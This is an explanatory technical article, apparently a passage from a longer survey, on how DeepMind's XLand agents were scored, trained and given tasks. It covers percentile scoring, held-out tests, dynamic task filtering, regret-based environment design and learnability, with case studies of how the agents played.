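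The rule sorts each agent's scores separately, so it doesn't account for which task each score came from. An agent with A's five percentages in reverse order, failing on goal 1 and excelling on goal 5, would tie with A. An agent that ranks as better may therefore not score higher on every task, or even on most tasks.

A rule that leaves many pairs of agents unranked also makes it hard to choose which agents to keep. For most of training, the team compared only the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, and required their sum to be more than 1% higher. To pick a single winner from a group, it used the 10th percentile alone or, in the early stages, participation.

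### How a median can exceed 100%

The final agent of 2021 had a median normalised score of 112% on the test set, although the paper's formula gives a range from 0 to 1. Scores are sure to stay in that range only if the agent being scored is in the pool used to set the yardstick. For the test set, Stooke and colleagues used a fixed pool of agents from earlier phases of the project, which almost certainly explains the 112%. In the yellow-sphere example, suppose a new agent Z averages 520 against the tagger and 480 against the grabber. Z then guarantees 480, or 120% of the old yardstick. Adding Z to the pool would raise the yardstick to about 483, and the same performance would score 99%.

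Fixed divisors are good for tracking progress, because an agent that scores higher than an earlier one on the same tasks, with the same co-players, has improved. The 112% is much less informative to an outsider. It means that on half the test the agent earned at least 12% more than the best combination of some older DeepMind agents could guarantee, but it doesn't show whether the best possible score is slightly higher or three times as high. Scores on different kinds of task are also hard to compare. Stooke and colleagues report higher normalised scores on competitive games and on goals with many predicates, and present this as the greatest improvement in the hardest parts of the space. But some of the older agents had trained only on simpler games, such as those with one predicate, so the baseline may be weakest on the harder tasks.

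A score is easier for outsiders to interpret when it is compared with an absolute limit. No XLand task from 2021 can give a reward above 900, so the final agent's average of 585 on the hand-authored tasks is at least 65% of what a perfect player would score. Easy tasks can raise this average, however, and one of the hand-authored tasks rewards the player for staying where it starts.

DeepMind changed its scoring method for AdA, the agent trained in XLand 2.0. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* uses 1,000 generated test tasks, along with 30 single-player and 28 multi-player tasks written by hand. It divides the agent's score on each task by the score of a copy that was trained further (fine-tuned) on the test tasks. Some such correction was necessary because the longest trials in XLand 2.0 can yield four times as much reward as the shortest. The researchers also varied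 the number of trials per task to measure improvement with practice as well as performance on the first attempt.

A score of 100% in 2023 means that an agent does as well on an unfamiliar task as a closely related agent that has trained on it. This standard is more demanding than beating older agents, and easier to explain. But the trained agent is a copy of the laboratory's own agent and may share its weaknesses. If neither happens to find the solution to a task, the copy gets no reward to learn from, and the standard is set too low.

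### The test tasks of 2021

The main test set has 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent plays each pair with each of seven co-players, making 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moves, another acts at random, and the other five are trained agents from earlier in the project.

A few thousand tasks drawn at random could miss whole regions of XLand, so the designers took most of the worlds from a separate training run, in which an agent learned to find one object while the terrain evolved around it. The program altered an existing world, let the agent attempt it 100 times, and kept it if the agent succeeded at least once but in fewer than half of the attempts. The surviving worlds grew more complicated as the agent improved, so sampling evenly across the run gave a range from open rooms to mazes with narrow paths and hidden objects. The designers also added worlds with rare features, such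 as a central island or a door-like bottleneck, and put 12 objects in every world, one for each combination of colour and shape.

The games have two or three players, up to three options per goal and up to three predicates per option. The designers chose equal numbers of games from each band of competitiveness and balance, and within each band equal numbers of simple and complicated games. The test therefore covers a wide range of games, but the percentiles depend on the mix the designers chose, so doubling the number of easy games would raise them even if the agent stayed the same.

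A second collection, the validation set, has 2,900 pairs of a world and a game. The team used it to make decisions during training, such as which agents to copy, and kept the test set for reporting results, because choosing agents by their test scores would gradually fit those choices to the test. The validation co-players were initially the motionless and random ones, and each round of training added its best agent, so the standard for validation scores changed during training.

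The 42 hand-authored tasks are easier to interpret, because each has a recognisable purpose. They include versions of hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill. In "Stop Rolling", a sphere starts at the top of a slope and the agent must keep it off the floor below without holding it. In "Make Follow", the co-player follows the agent, which must lead it to a floor of a particular colour.

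### What "held out" means

The team created a set of unique games and divided them between the test and validation sets. Two games counted as the same if recolouring the objects turned one into the other. Whenever the training generator produced a game that was the same as one of these, the program rejected it. The program did the same for worlds, and the team kept all 42 hand-authored tasks out of training.

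Without the check that keeps test games out of training, agents would probably have trained on many of the simplest test games. The full space of games is very large, but it contains fewer than 180,000 two-player games in which each goal is a single predicate or its negation, and an agent in the final generation played about 700,000 games.

The check applied to whole games, so a training game could differ from a test game by one predicate, or give the agent the same goal and change only the co-player's. For example, the agents never trained on hide and seek, but they did train on games in which their own goal was to see the other player and that player had a goal other than hiding. Since an agent observes only its own goal, the seeker's instruction was already familiar, but the agent had not trained against an opponent trying to stay out of sight.

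### Inside and outside the training distribution

The generator made training, validation and test tasks in much the same way, but filtered the training tasks to suit the agent's ability. A held-out task from the generator therefore has new details but is typical of the tasks used in training. Researchers call testing on such tasks an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses tasks that the training process would never or almost never produce.

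Kirk and colleagues argue that if an agent trains on a generator's full range except for a few withheld samples, testing it on those samples shows little about generalisation beyond the fact that it has not memorised its training levels. They still recommend such tests as the minimum standard for all reinforcement learning. XLand's generated test is somewhat stronger than that, because five of its seven co-players were absent from training.

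The survey also separates degrees of novelty. In one example, an agent trains in some worlds where friction varies from 0.5 to 1 and gravity is fixed at 1, and in others where gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 and friction is fixed at 1. A test with friction at 0.7 and gravity at 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 combines values the agent has only seen separately, which the survey calls combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect a standard agent to cope with it. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) uses the same framework, with separate training and test distributions over such physical properties.

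An XLand test of whether agents can combine familiar elements in new ways would withhold a whole family of goals from training. For example, the agent could train with purple cubes and with orange floors, but never on a goal that requires putting a purple cube on an orange floor. The 2021 procedure withheld individual games instead, so it doesn't test whether an agent could handle a combination that was systematically missing from training.

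Evidence of how agents perform out of distribution has to come mainly from the hand-authored tasks, and only some of them provide it. Finding a cube in a complex world, for example, is an ordinary XLand task. Others differ from anything the generator produces, because its worlds always have a connected playable area. One puts the target on a high floor with no ramp leading to it, and another puts it across a chasm that players cannot get out of if they fall in.

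A common way to put a number on generalisation is to subtract the test score from the training score:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi)=R(\pi,\text{training tasks})-R(\pi,\text{test tasks}).$$

Kirk and colleagues warn that an agent acting at random has a gap of about zero between its training and test scores, and that the gap means little when rewards on the two sets are not comparable. Both warnings apply to XLand, where the training tasks also keep changing with the agent's ability. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting performance on several test sets, each aimed at one type of generalisation. XLand's 51 percentiles instead show how widespread an agent's failures are, but not what the failed tasks have in common. An agent that fails at everything involving a chasm can have the same percentiles as one whose failures are scattered across unrelated tasks.

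## How agents are trained and how their next tasks are chosen

An untrained agent in a random XLand task will usually wander for two minutes without receiving any reward, and reinforcement learning cannot improve a policy that never receives reward. A well-trained agent learns just as little from a task it has mastered. The 2021 system therefore had to find suitable tasks as well as train agents on them. It updated an agent's network over seconds, changed the agent's training tasks over hours, and replaced one generation of agents with the next over days.

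### Updating the network

Stooke and colleagues trained each agent on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which processed about 50,000 timesteps a second, or about 55 complete games. They adjusted the agent's weights with V-MPO, an earlier DeepMind method. V-MPO relies on a value function, a part of the network that estimates how much reward the agent will still collect in the game. If an action leads to more reward than the value function predicted, V-MPO makes that action more likely in similar situations. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, since a lucky batch of games could otherwise overwrite behaviour that works.

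The network has a recurrent core, which carries a summary of past observations from one timestep to the next. The core receives the image and the readings but not the goal. A predictor uses the summary to estimate which of the goal's predicates are currently true. During training, the simulator supplies the correct answers, so the network learns to make these estimates from the agent's observations. A goal-attention module then uses the goal to select the relevant parts of the summary.

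The module takes advantage of a mathematical property of XLand's goals. Hold the world, the co-players and their goals fixed, and write $V^*(g)$ for the most reward that any policy can expect on goal $g$. If the goal consists of options $\hat g_1,\dots,\hat g_k$, then

$$V^*(g)\ \ge\ \max_i V^*(\hat g_i),$$

because a player can always ignore every option but one. The whole goal can also be worth more than its best option. Blue, whose goal is to see red or stand on the orange floor, can collect reward for seeing red until red hides, then walk to the floor and collect there. Stooke and colleagues call this property value consistency. Their theorem includes an upper bound as well, but the printed version gets it by adding predicates to the options, which can only make a goal harder. Removing predicates would give a valid upper bound. The mistake doesn't affect the network, which uses only the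 lower bound.

At every timestep, the module estimates the value of the whole goal and of each option pursued alone. If an option has a higher estimate than the whole goal, the module passes on the representation for that option, and the agent acts on it. Training then pulls the estimate for the whole goal towards the higher estimate.

In one test, the agent's goal had three options, including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting it near a yellow sphere. At first the agent could see the pyramid and the floor but no yellow sphere, and its estimate for the whole goal stayed close to its estimate for the floor option. About 2.5 seconds into the game, a yellow sphere came into view, the estimate for the sphere option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

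### Filtering tasks

The team called its method of selecting training tasks dynamic task generation. A program proposes a task, and the agent and a control policy that acts at random each play it ten times. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

1. The agent has not already solved it: $\Pr[R_\pi > m_{\text{s}}] < m_{\text{solved}}$. With the paper's example thresholds of 450 points and 0.1, a single score above 450 in ten games rules the task out.
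2. The agent does better than the random policy: $\Pr[R_\pi > R_{\text{cont}} + m_{>}] > m_{>\text{cont}}$. With thresholds of 2 points and 0.9, the agent has to beat the random policy by more than 2 points in all ten games.
3. The random policy does badly: $V_{\text{cont}} < m_{\text{cont}}$. With a threshold of 5, the program rejects any task on which random actions earn an average of 5 points or more.

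Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's score in a game, $R_{\text{cont}}$ is the random policy's score, and $V_{\text{cont}}$ is its average score. The comparison with random play guards against tasks that reward the agent for something it didn't do, such as one where the sphere rolls to the pyramid by itself.

For example, a task passes all three tests if the agent scores between 20 and 300 on it and the random policy never scores more than 2. If the agent scores 400 nine times and 0 once, the task fails the second test. With these thresholds, the filter selects tasks on which the agent always scores above zero but never very high.

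The best thresholds change as the agent improves. Strict thresholds that help a new agent find its first rewards may later leave it with nothing new to learn. The team therefore used population-based training, in which several agents train side by side, each with its own filter thresholds, learning rate and limit on how far V-MPO could move the policy. From time to time, the program compared two agents by their score percentiles on the validation tasks. If one was better, a copy of it replaced the other, with the same weights and current training tasks but slightly altered settings.

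From the third generation of agents onwards, the filter increasingly selected stronger co-players, more competitive games and goals with fewer options. It also selected tasks in which more predicates had to change from their starting state before the agent could receive any reward. These trends arose without anyone programming them, because the filter rejected easier tasks as the agent mastered them, which left a larger share of harder ones.

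### Generations and self reward-play

Training from scratch was difficult even with a task filter and a population of agents, so the team trained five generations in sequence. The best agent of each generation became a teacher for the next. New agents first learned partly by distillation, adjusting their networks to imitate the teacher's actions, and then improved through reinforcement learning. The teacher also joined the pool of co-players, so each new generation trained against stronger opponents.

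The first two generations did not train on XLand's ordinary reward. They used self reward-play, which pays the agent for satisfying its goal and then for undoing it:

$$r^{\text{srp}}_t = |r_t - r_{t-1}|,$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward. If the goal is to have the purple sphere near the black pyramid, the agent earns a point when it brings them together, another when it separates them, and so on for the rest of the game. The discount factor drops to zero at each of these changes, so only the time to the next change matters and the agent has a reason to be quick.

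Self reward-play helps exploration by giving an agent a point for a change that ends its ordinary reward. Without this point, an agent that cannot see its reward can learn to leave objects alone, because it may already be earning the reward and moving an object could end it. Self reward-play also supplies tasks of suitable difficulty. An agent that has just brought two objects together is well placed to separate them, and then has to work out how to bring them together again.

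XLand rewards an agent for keeping a goal satisfied, which the method does not teach. The best agent after two generations earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its normalised score at the 10th percentile was 23%. The next three generations trained on the ordinary reward and raised that score to 82%.

### What each part contributed

Stooke and colleagues tested parts of the training method by removing them. In the early stage, agents trained with the full method earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion timesteps, which takes nearly four days at 50,000 timesteps a second. The team then removed task filtering, the zero discount and finally self reward-play. Each removal significantly reduced the share of tasks on which agents earned some reward, and agents trained without all three failed to learn any meaningful policy.

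For the later stage, the team used agents that began by imitating a teacher trained with self reward-play. It trained them for 20 billion timesteps and compared their scores at the 10th percentile. Replacing population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings reduced the best agent's score by about 20%. Also replacing goal attention with a simpler network reduced it by about another 30%. Removing task filtering led to a drop of about 65%.

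Task filtering clearly mattered most, but these figures do not measure each part's separate contribution. The 30% for goal attention comes from a system that already lacked population-based training, and goal attention might matter more or less in the full system. It is also unclear from the paper whether the 65% for task filtering is relative to the full system or to what remained after the other two removals. In the second case, the three removals together left about a fifth of the original score.

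To test whether generations helped, the team kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth. The fifth did better even after equal training time, so longer training alone did not explain its advantage. Part of the advantage may have come from starting again with a new network. In 2023, the team behind AdA distilled an agent into a new network of the same design, and the new agent did much better than the old one would have with the same total experience. Repeating the distillation helped again, but less. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* suggests that distillation lets an agent escape harmful representations formed early in training.

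### Choosing tasks by regret

The 2021 filter worked, but its thresholds had no theoretical basis, and finding good values required a population of agents. Researchers in unsupervised environment design had already looked for a principled way to choose tasks. In this approach, a designer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program sets them to suit the learning agent. Researchers call each complete configuration a level.

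Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the approach and compared three rules for choosing levels. Drawing them at random rarely produces a real maze, because scattered blocks seldom line up into walls. Choosing the levels on which the agent does worst produces levels that nobody can solve. Their own rule is to choose the levels with the most regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the score the agent gets:

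$$\text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the level, $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect there, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level. An invented example shows how the rules differ:

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Winding maze | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
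| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that maximises regret would choose the maze, whereas one that minimises the agent's score would choose the walled-off goal, from which the agent can learn nothing. If the agent's training in turn makes its largest regret on any level as small as possible, the result is a minimax regret policy.

Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for every level, which nobody has. PAIRED, the algorithm that Dennis and colleagues proposed, uses a second agent, called the antagonist, as a substitute. An adversary builds a level, and both the antagonist and the agent being trained, called the protagonist, play it several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The adversary and antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

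The adversary gets no reward for an impossible level, since both agents score zero. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, because the antagonist finishes an easy level sooner. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the adversary has to find a harder one.

Dennis and colleagues proved that if the three learners reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist are jointly doing as well as they can, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. They also proved that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Some policy must be able to do this, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the range of scores within either group. XLand's scores don't meet the second condition if any reward counts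 as success, because successes then range from 1 to 900 while failure is 0. Neither proof shows that training will reach an equilibrium.

In experiments, PAIRED did better than the alternatives on mazes designed by people. Its agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained on the levels where they did worst solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels solved neither.

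### Prioritised level replay

PAIRED's adversary learns slowly, so its levels can lag behind the agents. A quicker approach is to generate levels at random and repeat the useful ones. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes this as the opposite of PAIRED, since it selects levels instead of designing them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced the method and tested it on Procgen, the suite of 16 procedurally generated games. Combined with the leading method of the time, it improved test scores by more than 76% over standard training.

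The original algorithm scored levels by temporal-difference error, a measure of how wrong the agent's expectations were from one timestep to the next:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The value function predicts $V(s_t)$ before the step. One timestep later, the reward and the new prediction give a better-informed estimate of the same value. A large difference between the two estimates suggests that the agent still has something to learn from the level.

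Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, turned the method into an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee. It keeps an archive of high-scoring levels and repeats the following steps:

1. With probability $p$, choose a level from the archive, and otherwise generate a new one.
2. If the level is new, let the agent play it without updating the weights, then score it. Add it to the archive if there is room or if it scores higher than the lowest entry, which it then replaces.
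3. If the level comes from the archive, let the agent play it, update the weights and score the level again.

The choice from the archive depends on staleness as well as score. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) defines staleness by how long ago the algorithm last sampled a level. A score goes out of date as the agent learns, so the algorithm has to go back to neglected levels. The probability of drawing level $i$ is a weighted mixture,

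$$P_i = (1-s)\,P^{\text{score}}_i + s\,P^{\text{stale}}_i,$$

where $s$ sets the weight of staleness.

In step 2, the agent plays many new levels but does not learn from them, because training on random levels favours policies that suit typical levels and neglect difficult ones. Jiang and colleagues showed that if a share $p$ of training uses levels with the most regret and the rest uses random ones, the equilibrium policy's worst regret can exceed the minimum by up to $2(1-p)$ times the range of possible scores. This is 20% of the range at $p=0.9$ and the entire range at $p=0.5$, where the bound guarantees nothing. Training only on archived levels removes the excess. As with PAIRED, the guarantee holds at equilibrium, which training may not reach.

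In a car-racing game, the new version did significantly better than the original on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, although it learned from half as much driving. In mazes, both versions did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. PAIRED had particular trouble with car racing, where its adversary found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks became easier during training. Jiang and colleagues warn that level replay depends on the levels its generator proposes, and that random search may stop finding useful ones in more complex environments.

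### Three ways of choosing tasks in XLand 2.0

The AdA team compared uniform sampling, a filter and level replay for choosing tasks in XLand 2.0, where an episode gives the agent several trials at a task. The filter was adapted from the 2021 version, with a control policy that did nothing instead of acting at random. The agent and the control policy each attempted a task ten times. A task passed only if the agent scored 40% or more of the available timesteps in no more than five attempts. The agent's scores also had to vary, and it had to do clearly better than the control policy in at least one attempt, whereas the 2021 example thresholds required this in all ten.

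Another test rejected tasks on which an agent could score too well by doing nothing. The threshold was a score of 1.1 times the length of a trial, but a player can earn at most 1 point per timestep, so if the length is measured in timesteps, the test could not reject any task.

For level replay, the team used an archive of 1,000 tasks, a replay probability of 0.2 and a staleness weight of 0.2. It adapted the scoring to count prediction errors from the last trial only, because an agent that is still experimenting in its first trial makes large errors even if experimenting is the right thing to do. It also averaged the errors over timesteps so that longer trials would not score higher, and corrected for the number of trials, since errors are usually larger in the last of two trials than in the last of six.

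Both the filter and level replay produced much better agents than uniform sampling, on the first attempt and after practice. Level replay did best, especially when agents had many trials. Agents trained with it also learned more per timestep early in training. For the same amount of computation, the filter was slightly ahead at first, perhaps because its ten test attempts per task helped it select better tasks, but level replay later overtook it. Both methods tended to select simple tasks at first and more complex ones as the agent improved.

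The advantage over uniform sampling is large and consistent with the 2021 result for filtering. The ranking of level replay above the filter is less certain, because the team trained each version from only one random starting point, reasoning that its results varied little between runs. The filter also has many more thresholds than level replay, and in 2023 the team had no population of agents to tune them.

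For two-player tasks, level replay chose the co-player along with the world and the game. The pool of co-players began with a random policy and gained a copy of the learning agent every 500 million frames. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) explains why worlds and co-players should be chosen together. The world and the co-player that each cause the most regret on average may not make the most difficult pair. For example, an agent might struggle against a fast opponent only on a track with sharp turns. Samvelyan's method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps a separate archive of worlds for each co-player.

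### Do the estimates measure regret?

AdA's task scores came from temporal-difference error, which the team admitted tends to grow as the agent earns more reward. A task the agent already does well on can therefore score as if the agent still had a lot to learn from it. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* nevertheless attributes the advantage of level replay to a "regret-based curriculum".

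The two most common estimates of regret have a similar problem. Positive value loss (PVL) averages the occasions on which the agent did better than its value function predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the value function with the agent's highest score so far on the level, $R_{\max}$:

$$\text{PVL}=\frac1T\sum_t\max\Big(\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\ 0\Big),\qquad \text{MaxMC}=\frac1T\sum_t\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

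The constant $\lambda$ controls how quickly later errors lose weight. Both formulas rely on the value function, so if it underestimates the agent's chances on a level that the agent always solves, the level gets a high score even though its true regret is close to zero.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested the MaxMC and PVL estimates in a simulation of a robot that navigates by laser range readings. They calculated both for 2,500 levels, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with success rate but was unrelated to whether a level was at the edge of the robot's ability. PVL was weakly related to this, but it was so noisy that it often gave high priority to levels the robot had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, since a robot with such a limited view can't predict its future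 reward well. When several robots shared the space, the leading methods did no better than random sampling.

The results supported the theory itself better. In the single-robot version, the researchers could check which levels were solvable, and they ranked those by failure rate, which is close to true regret. Agents trained on this ranking did as well as any in the study. The ranking did not work when the pool included impossible levels, because the robot always fails those and they rank highest.

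Rutherford and colleagues propose ranking levels by learnability, a measure from earlier work on curricula:

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is now the agent's success rate on the level. The first factor is the chance that an attempt will show the agent what success looks like, and the second is how much room it has to improve. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 95% of the time scores about 0.05, and an impossible level scores 0. The calculation doesn't use the value function at all.

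Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, typically tries out 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 most learnable, and trains the agent on an equal mix of these and random levels for the next 50 updates. They tested it on the robot simulation, on simple mazes and on XLand-MiniGrid, the flat version of XLand. They compared the methods on the solvable levels where each method's agents did worst, and Sampling for Learnability was the most robust of the practical methods in all these environments. On XLand-MiniGrid, it did better than random sampling and level replay in the same computing time as level replay.

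These results cast doubt on regret as the explanation for AdA's success, but level replay did produce better agents in XLand 2.0. The study also didn't test the exact score AdA used, and its environments were much smaller.

Learnability would need some adapting for the 3D XLand, where a score can range from zero to the number of timesteps. Rutherford and colleagues note that $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and suggest using the variance of the rewards where scores are graded. AdA's filter already used a crude version of this by requiring the agent's scores to vary.

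### Environment design in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers use different measures to choose levels. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, citing the findings of Rutherford and colleagues. *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret but changes the estimate to account for how the environment moves from one state to the next, and combines it with a measure called co-learnability. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of a task and a level, two things XLand had varied together since 2021.

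*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that learnability does poorly in a simple maze with a key and a locked door added. In most random mazes, the agent can walk straight to the goal without using either. In a few, the door blocks the only route, so the agent must fetch the key first. These mazes are the most important to practise and the hardest to find. On test mazes that required the key, agents trained with Sampling for Learnability performed poorly, and those trained with level replay using PVL or MaxMC performed extremely poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability loses useful information because it depends only on whether an attempt succeeded, not on what happened along the way.

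Mead and colleagues' own estimate, maximised negative advantage, is high when an attempt goes wrong after a promising start. Suppose the value function predicts a score of 0.3 when the agent enters a maze and 0.8 when it picks up the key, but the agent then gets lost and scores 0. If the 0.8 was accurate, the agent could have done better, and its regret on that attempt was about 0.8. PVL would instead count the moment when the predicted score rose. An overoptimistic value function could still make the new estimate too high, so Mead and colleagues set it to zero for any level that the agent has never solved. Level replay worked better with this estimate than with either of the older ones.

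They also returned to PAIRED's idea of a program that learns to build levels. Such a program normally builds a whole maze before receiving a single score, which makes it hard to tell which walls were responsible for the score. Their generator, DEGen, builds each part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, so it gets feedback throughout the attempt. DEGen performed best on the key mazes. When they enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, every method they tested got worse, but DEGen's lead grew. At those sizes, random generation was too unlikely to produce a maze in which the key mattered.

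The comparison measured training by the number of updates to the agent, which favors DEGen because training with it takes about four times as long as with level replay. DEGen also needs to know which part of the layout the agent is about to see. This is simple on a flat grid but much harder with XLand's first-person camera, because one ramp can hide half the arena. Mead and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written simulator with a world model, a neural network that would directly generate what the agent sees and could learn to make it challenging.

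## What the first agents did on new tasks and with new players

Between the second and fifth generations, the 2021 agents improved mostly by scoring higher on tasks, not by scoring on more of them. The best agent after two generations earned some reward on 91% of the held-out test tasks, with a normalised score of 23% at the 10th percentile and 79% at the median. The final, fifth-generation agent earned some reward on 95%, with scores of 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. (A chart in DeepMind's announcement shows 94% and 110% instead of 95% and 112%.) On the 42 hand-authored tasks, the final agent averaged 585 points out of 900.

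On roughly nine in ten test tasks, the final agent earned at least 82% of what the best mixture of older DeepMind agents could guarantee. This is probably the most impressive of these figures, because the second-generation agent was so weak on its worst tasks.

### "Humanly solvable" tasks

According to the paper's abstract, the final agent scores in "every one of our humanly solvable evaluation levels". This is roughly true of the generated test set but not of the hand-authored one.

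On a few percent of the generated tasks, none of DeepMind's agents ever scored a point. Stooke and colleagues found that nearly all of these tasks required the agent to make the co-player hold an object or to put the co-player on a particular floor. They judged these tasks, and one with a physics bug, impossible even for a human. Without them, the agent's participation, the share of tasks on which it scores at all, is 100%.

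The team checked whether tasks were impossible only after the agents had failed them, and its case is weaker for the floor tasks than for the holding tasks. Players in XLand can push each other, and a tagged player reappears where it started, so a person might sometimes get an opponent onto the right floor. The team wrote only that this "can" be impossible.

For the hand-authored tasks, the paper's own list marks six of the 42 as ones where the final agent never scored:

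- In "Find Cube With Teaser", the agent can see the cube but has no direct route to it.
- In "Make Follow Easy" and "Make Follow Hard", it has to lead a co-player that follows it to a floor of a given colour.
- In "Sheep Herder", it has to make the other player stand near a set of objects.
- In "Tool Use Climb 1", it has to use objects to reach a higher floor.
- In "Tool Use Gap 2", it has to cross a wide gap.

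At least one of these tasks is certainly solvable, because the agent learned "Make Follow Easy" after half an hour of extra training. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* (2021), an essay on the forum LessWrong that explains the paper to non-specialists, names three of the six and says a human could easily do them. The abstract's sentence is therefore accurate only with the word "generated" added.

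### How the agents played

In complex tasks, an agent's score doesn't show which strategy it used, because many strategies work well enough. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a later article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, contrasts such tasks with the Atari game Pong, where an agent that scores well must be able to return the ball because there is no other way to win.

"Stop Rolling", in which the agent has to keep a sphere off the floor below a slope without holding it, shows the difference. Its goal is

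$$g = \neg\,\text{on(purple sphere, red floor)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(me, purple sphere)}.$$

The best agent of the fourth generation picked the sphere up and dropped it. Both conditions held while the sphere was falling, so each drop earned a few points without the agent doing what the task's name describes. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and then blocked its way down. It often pinned the sphere between its body and a wall, and could then stand still and collect reward until time ran out.

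Stooke and colleagues compared the same two agents on several other hand-authored games. In capture the flag, both could find the opponent's cube, but the older agent often failed to find its way back and often got tagged, while the newer one usually returned. In hide-and-seek, the older agent moved erratically as the hider, while the newer one moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and around to the far side of a platform. As the seeker, the older agent stopped once the hider was in view and then lost it, while the newer one stayed close behind the hider.

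The agents' play in rock-paper-scissors was less impressive. The co-player in this version always goes for the yellow sphere, and purple beats yellow, so the agent could win by holding the purple sphere for the whole game. Neither agent sought it out. The older one picked up a sphere more or less at random and earned nothing when it happened to be black, which loses to yellow. The newer one stole the yellow sphere and fought to keep it. That works, but it is harder than holding the purple one, and it suggests that the agent had a useful habit of taking whatever its opponent was holding and had not worked out which colour beats which.

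### Three case studies

The paper examines three games closely and tends to describe the agents' behavior in them as reasoning, tool use and experimentation. It also allows for a simpler explanation, that a stuck agent moves objects around until something changes. How well each explanation fits varies from game to game.

In the first example, the agent was carrying a black pyramid to an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere and took the pyramid to the sphere instead. Stooke and colleagues see a hint that the agent was intentionally deciding which option to pursue. Random shuffling is a poor explanation, since the agent changed course within moments of seeing the sphere. But the network's design explains a good deal, since the designers built its goal-attention module to compare options and switch to the best one. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* makes this criticism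 and concludes that the switch is much less impressive than it looks.

In the second game, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp, a layout the training generator never produces. The agent circled the block and then began throwing objects around. About five seconds in, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, its estimate of future reward rose sharply, and it walked up the slab to the pyramid.

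Stooke and colleagues give two possible explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden under the objects, or it may have learned that moving objects around is a good policy when nothing better is available. The second seems more likely, because nothing the agent did before the slab landed required a plan for a ramp. The freezing is harder to attribute to luck, but an agent that had often frozen rolling objects and walked up ramps could have used a lucky throw without having intended it. DeepMind's announcement includes recordings of the agent reaching the same pyramid in several different ways, so the success was not a single fluke. DeepMind also acknowledges there that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental", though they occur consistently.

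It is unclear how often the agent succeeded, and the published record is inconsistent. The announcement's chart of performance on new tasks includes one called "Tool use", but according to the paper's list, the agent never scored on "Tool Use Climb 1", whose description matches the case study. The contradiction would disappear if "Tool Use Climb 1" needed several ramps, as the LessWrong essay suggests, but the list includes no such requirement. It would also disappear if the list contained a mistake.

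The third game is a small logic puzzle. The agent had three cubes in a large open room and a goal with a single option:

$$\text{near(black, purple)} \wedge \text{near(yellow, purple)} \wedge \neg\,\text{near(black, yellow)}.$$

The solution is to put the cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle. The puzzle's three predicates have eight combinations of true and false, and only one earns reward, so the puzzle is fairly easy by XLand's formal measure. It is physically hard because very few arrangements of three cubes in a large room satisfy all three predicates.

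The agent first brought all three cubes together. At about ten seconds it turned to look at them. The yellow and black cubes were too close together, and it began to rearrange them. It kept looking and rearranging until, at around 50 seconds, it happened on an arrangement that satisfied the goal. It then looked again and stopped.

The simpler account fits best here, and Stooke and colleagues come close to adopting it. They suggest that an agent that can't work out the answer may fall back on shuffling the objects and checking the result by eye. The agent could clearly recognise a solution without seeing its reward. Comparing it with a policy that shuffles the cubes at random and stops when the goal holds could show whether it was also searching intelligently, but they don't report such a comparison.

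### Changing the goal in the middle of a game

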